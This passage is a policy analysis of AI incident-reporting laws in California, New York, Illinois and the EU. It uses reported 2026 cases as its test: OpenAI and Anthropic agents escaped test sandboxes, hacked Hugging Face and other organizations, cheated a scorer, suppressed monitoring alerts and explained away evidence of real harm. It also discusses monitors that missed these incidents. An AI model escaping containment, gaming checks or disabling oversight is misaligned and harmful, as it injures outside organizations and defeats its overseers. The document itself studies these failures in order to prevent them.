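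Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them. Fortune (2026) reported that after the Midas Project complained about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta later announced that he was investigating the attack by OpenAI's models.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance. The Midas complaint fits this prediction, since Midas worked from documents OpenAI had published and could not have done the same for an incident OpenAI kept secret. Whistleblowers can report to the attorney general, who must publish anonymized annual summaries from 2027, according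 to the National Law Review.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. In the example, the report is probably due on March 4 and goes to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. It contains the same few facts as California's report.

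The report is exempt from New York's public records law and, under New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), stays exempt if the office sends it to another government body. The office can share more than California's can, because it can pass on summaries of internal-use risk assessments as well as incident reports. It must also consider sending them to the attorney general. Starting in January 2028, the office will send anonymized annual reports to the governor and legislative leaders.

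New York's office can go further by writing rules. It may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", including for information produced after a critical safety incident, under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026). It could therefore require developers to publish a short account of an incident's cause once they have fixed the problem. The other two states have not invited their agencies to write such rules as clearly.

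In Illinois, the example company must report within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, who can seek a penalty. In New York and California, regulators would have to forward the report before the attorney general saw it. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) exempts incident reports from the state's freedom-of-information law and requires the first anonymized annual report by January 2029. A competitor that relied on that annual report would wait 22 months. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the annual report public, but the act only requires the agency to send it to the governor and the legislature.

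The competitor may learn more from Illinois's audits. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed, and any material departures from the law's requirements, and it must recommend improvements. Readers could therefore check whether the auditor relied on management's own account, which was a weakness of Facebook's privacy assessments.

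The audit covers the section of the law on safety frameworks and transparency, not the one on incident reporting. An auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own published procedure for handling incidents, but not necessarily whether it had reported them to the state. The developer can also redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of material it removed and why. Even state officials may see only a redacted copy.

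Neither New York nor Illinois requires officials to publish penalties or settlements. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the attorney general has to seek them in a civil lawsuit. Illinois has the same caps and the same requirement. Such a lawsuit would normally be public, and attorneys general like to announce their victories. But neither law stops an attorney general from settling before suing and saying little about it. Victims can't bring the facts into court by suing for violations of either law, though they can still sue under other laws.

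### The European Union

The EU AI Act has two sets of reporting rules. One, in Article 55, applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must report relevant information about serious incidents and possible fixes "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Providers normally have up to 15 days to report an incident to the national authority, but only ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The article would apply in the example only if a company had built such a system on the model. The 2026 amendments to the act postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems.

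A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A deleted copy of the weights does not obviously meet this definition. But a 2025 code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and lists a model copying its own weights as an example. Under the code, the company's first report would be due on March 6.

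Companies are also expected to report much more under the code than under the state laws, including the chain of events, a root-cause analysis and any safeguard failures. The final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident, or by May 2 in the example. By then, the AI Office should have much of what a competitor would want to know.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect confidential information they obtain under the act, including trade secrets and source code. It does not prevent them from issuing warnings, and it allows them to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality agreement. The AI Office could therefore warn other developers that a model had falsified its logs, but it doesn't have to.

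The AI Office can also close the matter without publishing the outcome. Under Article 93, it may start a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, for example by keeping its monitoring software out of the model's reach, the Commission can make the promise binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. This is a commitment decision, like the one in TikTok's case. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the Commission to publish such decisions, but the European Commission's *Article 93*, in the version that includes the 2026 amendments, does not. The original text of Article 101, which covers fines, did not require publication either.

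The European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), protect business secrets in detail but have no article requiring publication. The developer can see the Commission's file only after receiving preliminary findings. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the unredacted documents, but they may not share them with the company. If one of these advisers takes a job with the developer or another company in the same market within three years after the investigation, the adviser and the developer must tell the Commission. These precautions are reasonable, since a file may contain another company's secrets, but they treat lessons passing between companies only as leaks to prevent.

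If the Commission opens formal proceedings over an AI model and finds no grounds for a fine, it issues a decision closing them. A company that builds products on the model and has complained about it can comment before the Commission closes the case. That company may be the only outsider with a right to know that the case is ending.

In practice, the Commission may well publish its AI Act decisions. It announces most of its important cases against technology companies, and the AI Act lets it set a deadline for companies to mark business secrets in a decision, which would help it prepare a public version. Outsiders can also request documents, although the Commission resisted when someone asked for X's risk report. Critics can complain when the Commission publishes DSA decisions late, but they would have to persuade it to publish AI Act decisions at all.

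### Arguments over wider publication

KQED contrasts AI incidents with data breaches. California requires a hacked company to tell the people whose data it exposed, but there is no similar duty to tell the public when a model escapes its developer's control. Public breach notices also help other companies. The privacy officers explained that they used these notices to get funding from their executives. But an AI incident often has no list of affected customers to notify, so a law would have to define which incidents the public should hear about.

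Arnold and Llerena first argue for wider reporting, which would include incidents that reveal unexpected behavior, dangerous capabilities or security failures, even when nobody is hurt. They would also let officials demand details, such as how hard it was for the model to escape, how long the developer took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. In the March example, the competitor would know from these answers whether to worry about its own model. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts asked many of the best questions about the attack by OpenAI's models, and could do so only because the attack was public.

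They don't propose publishing everything. They want clear confidentiality rules, and would let companies anonymize and combine some reports so that companies that look hard for problems don't suffer for finding them. Under a voluntary system, they note, an open company attracts more scrutiny than a secretive one. They would also let governments share what they learn with vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public.

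Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan argued in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that investigators need incident reports to include records of what an agent did, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used. Much of this is too sensitive to publish in full, but an investigator who has it can write a short, accurate public account of the cause. That would be difficult using only California's form.

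Supporters of SB 53 see its narrowness as an advantage. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure and incident reports leave room for experimentation while giving lawmakers information for better rules. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Too many trivial reports could make the important ones harder to notice. But so far the problem is too few reports, and lawmakers learn little from an incident law that doesn't cover a real attack on another company.

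Some developers now agree that the threshold is too high. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI had already disclosed the attack, so a wider duty would mostly affect future incidents and would also bind its competitors. That doesn't make the proposal a bad one, but OpenAI also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which wants narrow reporting duties.

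In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The title refers to the approach recommended in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which trusts developers to manage risks but lets the government check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues' summary emphasizes evidence for policymakers, which is a different goal from helping firms learn from each other. A state could achieve it without telling competitors anything.

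The usual argument against publication is that companies would report less, and it has force here even though reporting is compulsory. A developer can't lawfully hide an incident that clearly qualifies, but the developer is the first to decide whether its model's behavior was deceptive and whether that behavior materially increased catastrophic risk. If a report led straight to bad publicity, the developer would have a strong reason to decide that the incident didn't qualify. A clearer definition would make publication less likely to discourage reporting. For example, a law could require a report whenever a model disables monitoring or copies its weights without permission, whatever the developer thinks about catastrophic risk. The authority could then publish the cause and the fix after a few months.

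| Law | Report deadline | Who receives the report | What the public gets | Publicity of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | Anonymized annual report from January 2027 | Lawsuits normally public; no duty to publish settlements |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Anonymized annual report from January 2028; more if the office makes rules requiring it | Lawsuits normally public; no duty to publish settlements |
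| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Redacted audit reports from 2028; anonymized annual report by January 2029 | Lawsuits normally public; no duty to publish settlements |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No regular incident report required | No specific duty to publish fines or commitments |
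| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | National authority | No regular incident report required | Depends on national law and practice |

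## The 2026 AI agent break-ins as a test of disclosure

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction, had broken into other organizations' computer systems. Both companies had been testing how well the models could hack. By early December no regulator had closed a case over the break-ins, so other developers had to learn from what the two companies chose to publish, investigators the companies invited in, and outsiders' independent findings.

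### What became public, and when

OpenAI had tried to seal its test off from the internet and keep the agents from communicating. The agents got around both restrictions, traded messages on an improvised board, and spent several days in July attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 20, OpenAI's staff connected the attack to their own test. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection the next day and added details on July 28 and 29. Hugging Face published a 23-page report at about the same time, and Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were putting heavy pressure on OpenAI to say more.

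OpenAI published its fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26 with a technical report. On the same day METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published an investigation by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

Anthropic announced its models' break-ins on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Three different models had each gained access to a different organization, in separate tests going back to April, though news reports often mention only one model. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but the contractor's test environment had a live connection that neither company knew about. On September 9 Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January.

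The table scores each source on the last three items of the publicity scale: what failed, what the company changed, and whether the change worked.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Cause | Remedy | Proof that the remedy worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 21–29 | OpenAI's first post and updates | Partly | In outline | No |
| July 30 | Anthropic's first post | Partly, later corrected | In outline | No |
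| August 26 | OpenAI's full account | Yes | Yes | Only the company's own tests |
| August 26 | METR and Redwood's investigation | Yes, for the agents' behavior | Not its subject | No |
| August 31 and September 9 | Anthropic's follow-up posts | Mostly | Yes | Only the company's own tests |
| October | The EU AI Office's questions to both companies | No | No | No |
| November 16 | California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Allegations | Requested in general terms | No |
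| December 4–6 | Reports of coming EU proceedings | No | No | No |

### How the first explanations changed

Both companies published quickly and later had to correct their explanations. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the real internet was part of a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted this as what they believed. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs. It also blamed the models' tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real and their willingness to take harmful actions to finish a task.

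Anthropic tested this by rerunning parts of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the target was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A competitor that read only the July post would have checked its network connections. The September post would also give it reason to test how its models behave when a connection is left open.

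OpenAI's account of the motive changed too. In July it said the agents were trying to steal the test's answers, but by August it had found that most of them already had the answers. They kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check on how a model reached its answer, which they had read about online but which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing similar findings by METR's investigators, wrote that the agents had found a universal way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to trick the scorer. Securing the answers would therefore not have been enough to stop them.

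The August account also described a cause other developers could check for. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents that had no acceptable way to give up tried increasingly drastic alternatives.

Later accounts of how OpenAI detected the attack were also less favorable to the company than its first. OpenAI's first post said its security team had discovered the activity internally. Three days later Reuters, in an article listed in Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, cited sources who said OpenAI hadn't noticed for a week. In August OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had seen some of the agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 had not understood what the messages meant.

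Early accounts are useful, but a reporting system that collects only those will spread mistakes. California doesn't require updates, so it could be left with the equivalent of the July versions.

### Whether the fixes work

OpenAI's fixes included stronger isolation, tighter limits on internet access, and automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI ran its current monitoring system on the incident records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

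That is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at recognizing this kind of behavior, so the monitor should do well on the same incident. In early October, OpenAI also reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

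Anthropic disclosed that one of its new monitors, intended as a fix, would have missed the most serious incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behavior reliably. In a simulated version of the incident, the original model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing to do so about 30% of the time. The disclosure about the failed monitor is more useful to competitors than most of the enforcement outcomes described earlier, because it shows the risk of relying on a monitor that reads only a model's reasoning.

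No outsider has published a review of either company's fixes. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that independent investigators examine whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the root causes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower investigation first.

### What outside investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days for the August investigation. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

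However, OpenAI had some control over what they studied. Wijk and colleagues say the scope ran from June 26 to July 13, and Greenblatt says OpenAI defined the incident more narrowly, as July 7 to 13. Both periods leave out the warnings in May and the days from July 14 up to July 19, when agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems.

Anthropic has promised METR broader access, including to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first. While collecting records for METR, Anthropic's staff found a batch that their first search had missed, which included the January incident. METR does not appear to have published its findings on Anthropic's break-ins by early December.

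An investigator invited by a company can't reveal an incident that the company never mentions. On September 4, outside researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks. The EU code of practice didn't clearly require a report, because the episode was neither an obvious security breach nor a case of serious harm.

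OpenAI may have had little choice but to disclose the July attack, since Hugging Face had already announced it. The wiki episode suggests what can happen when no victim announces an incident first.

### What the authorities have added

The European Commission's AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarized in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, who didn't name the companies, said on October 14 that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The questions and answers are not public, so other developers learned which topics worried the regulator but not what it had found.

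California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it had misled the public about its safety practices and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

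The number alone doesn't show that OpenAI hid anything serious. OpenAI said in July that it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face attack, and many of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. But outsiders can't check, and Bonta says he couldn't either. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI refused to give details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

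OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. It cited its technical report, the independent investigation, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for disclosing such behavior, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of December 4 that the European Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment.

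### Whether other developers learned from OpenAI

Anthropic's response to OpenAI's disclosure is the clearest example in this field of one firm learning from another's failure. Two days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching its own records for similar behavior. It went through 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents by the next day. The two affected organizations it could reach hadn't noticed the intrusions, so without OpenAI's disclosure they might never have found out.

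Anthropic also strengthened its test environments, though its own incidents gave it less reason to do so. Its models had used a connection left open by mistake, while OpenAI's had broken out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's disclosure had shown it the need for this change. It moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation and built simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack.

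All of this happened without an order or a fine, and there is no sign that a regulator asked for it. That makes it better evidence of copying than Google's response to Italy's list for ChatGPT, but the evidence rests on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to look more careful than its main competitor, and the press was watching both companies closely.

The evidence on other developers is thinner:

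- **OpenAI** reported in August that two outside testing partners had found more incidents involving its models. It is unclear whether Anthropic's post prompted them to look.
- **Meta** had an incident that the contractor Irregular traced to the same fault Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, according to ComplexDiscovery. This shows that the lesson applied to Meta, but not that Meta found the problem by reading Anthropic's post.
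- **Google** does not appear to have published a comparable review. It may have done one privately.
- **The UK's AI Security Institute**, a government body that tests models, disclosed a failure of its own. In 10 of 122 runs of one test, agents had taken unapproved action against real people or organizations, UK AISI reported. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's disclosure led to the discovery.

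The lesson may spread further through contractors. Anthropic has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow practices such as confirming that the environment is sealed, making sure each task can be solved, and stating which systems are off limits. Because the contractor Irregular serves several developers, a change it makes for Anthropic could protect the others' tests too. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of common standards for internet access in such tests.

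The law firm Lowenstein Sandler sent alerts about both disclosures to businesses that use AI agents, but cautioned that two in nine days did not establish an industry pattern.

### The dispute over the research exemption

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to a company's research, testing and development before it puts a model on the market. Lawyers have argued that the act doesn't cover the break-ins, because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

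The Commission has some support in the text. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. If the exemption covered everything before release, the reference to development would mean very little. The companies could answer that this duty begins only once a model is on the market, and then covers the rest of its development.

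The answer may therefore differ by model. The exemption looks strongest for the model that led the attack, because OpenAI says it never meant to release that model. It looks weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and which OpenAI distinguished from the unreleased model. Anthropic's incidents also involved both an internal research model and versions of models it sells.

The act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but it defines this as a planned trial outside the laboratory, which fits poorly with tests that reached the real world by accident. The companies could also point out that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, after the break-ins, although the duties had applied for a year.

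If the companies win this argument, developers will have no duty under the act to contain models they test but never release. A reasoned decision to that effect would still be more useful than silence, because lawmakers could then see the gap.

### How the cases could end

| Ending | What failed | What the company must change | Whether it broke the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: judgment after a trial | Probably a lot, from documents and testimony | The text of any court order | Yes |
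| California: settlement | Little beyond the complaint | The terms, if the parties file them in court | No ruling |
| EU: fine | Potentially a lot, if the Commission publishes the decision | Possibly very little, as in X's case | Yes |
| EU: binding commitments | The Commission's concerns at most | The promises, if the Commission publishes them | No ruling |
| Either: case dropped | Nothing new | Nothing | Only if the authority or court explains its reasons |

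A trial would reveal the most to other developers, but it could be years away, and by then the models and test methods would have changed completely. A settlement is more likely, as in most cases of this kind. OpenAI might agree to specific safeguards without admitting that it had lacked them, so competitors would learn the remedy but get no official account of the failure. In this case, they could read the settlement alongside OpenAI's August report, which already explains much of the cause.

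In California, the court order Bonta is seeking matters more than the money. The complaint asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted every person who received a misleading statement, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices. An EU fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

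### When publication could do harm

Some AI findings are too dangerous to publish in full. Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. On December 5, 2026, they issued the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had told the US government about the weaknesses and restricted access to the findings, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency wanted them to pause the research, but the statement did not announce a pause.

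This statement reveals little more than that the weaknesses exist. Withholding the details is defensible because people can't replace a widely used form of encryption within the 90 days that a software company might get to fix an ordinary flaw. But the secrecy may not last long. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued for careful disclosure, and against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside a few labs or one country.

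Anthropic gave a different reason for secrecy in November. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers. This may be a sincere safety concern, since faster progress leaves less time to make models safe. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from its competitors, and readers can't tell which reason mattered more.

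The Hugging Face attack also showed that AI agents can misuse published material. The agents learned about the scoring check from a public paper and public code, and pursued it for days. Developers should assume that future models will read any accounts they publish of their tests.

### What to publish, and who should decide

Most of what other developers need to know about the break-ins is safe to publish. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that a contractor left a connection open, that agents got stuck on impossible tasks, that nobody was monitoring the tests, or that an early warning didn't reach the right people. The same is true of the dates, the number of incidents, the general remedy, and whether it passed a later test. A developer could publish these facts within weeks, mark them as provisional, and correct them later.

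Software flaws should stay secret until the software's makers have fixed them. OpenAI told the vendor about the flaws its agents had used. Victims should have a say in whether a developer names them. Anthropic withheld most of its records to protect the organizations its models had attacked. Working attack methods, stolen data and the hidden parts of future tests should normally stay confidential for longer.

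Developers shouldn't make these decisions alone, given the wiki episode and the gap between 27 and more than 80 incidents. They could propose redactions to an independent reviewer who has seen everything. METR has already done this for Anthropic's risk reports. METR (2025) judged the redactions in one report justified on balance and accurately marked, and METR (2026) had access to five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of a later one. When a reviewer finds that the missing evidence is important, as METR did in November, readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

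But METR can see only what a developer agrees to show it, and it can't overrule a redaction. A regulator that can demand the full record should make the final decision by a deadline and publish its reasons for anything it withholds. Security agencies should advise on findings such as the cryptographic weaknesses, where early publication could endanger people who have never used an AI model. They have no special reason to decide whether a developer may keep an unmonitored test secret.
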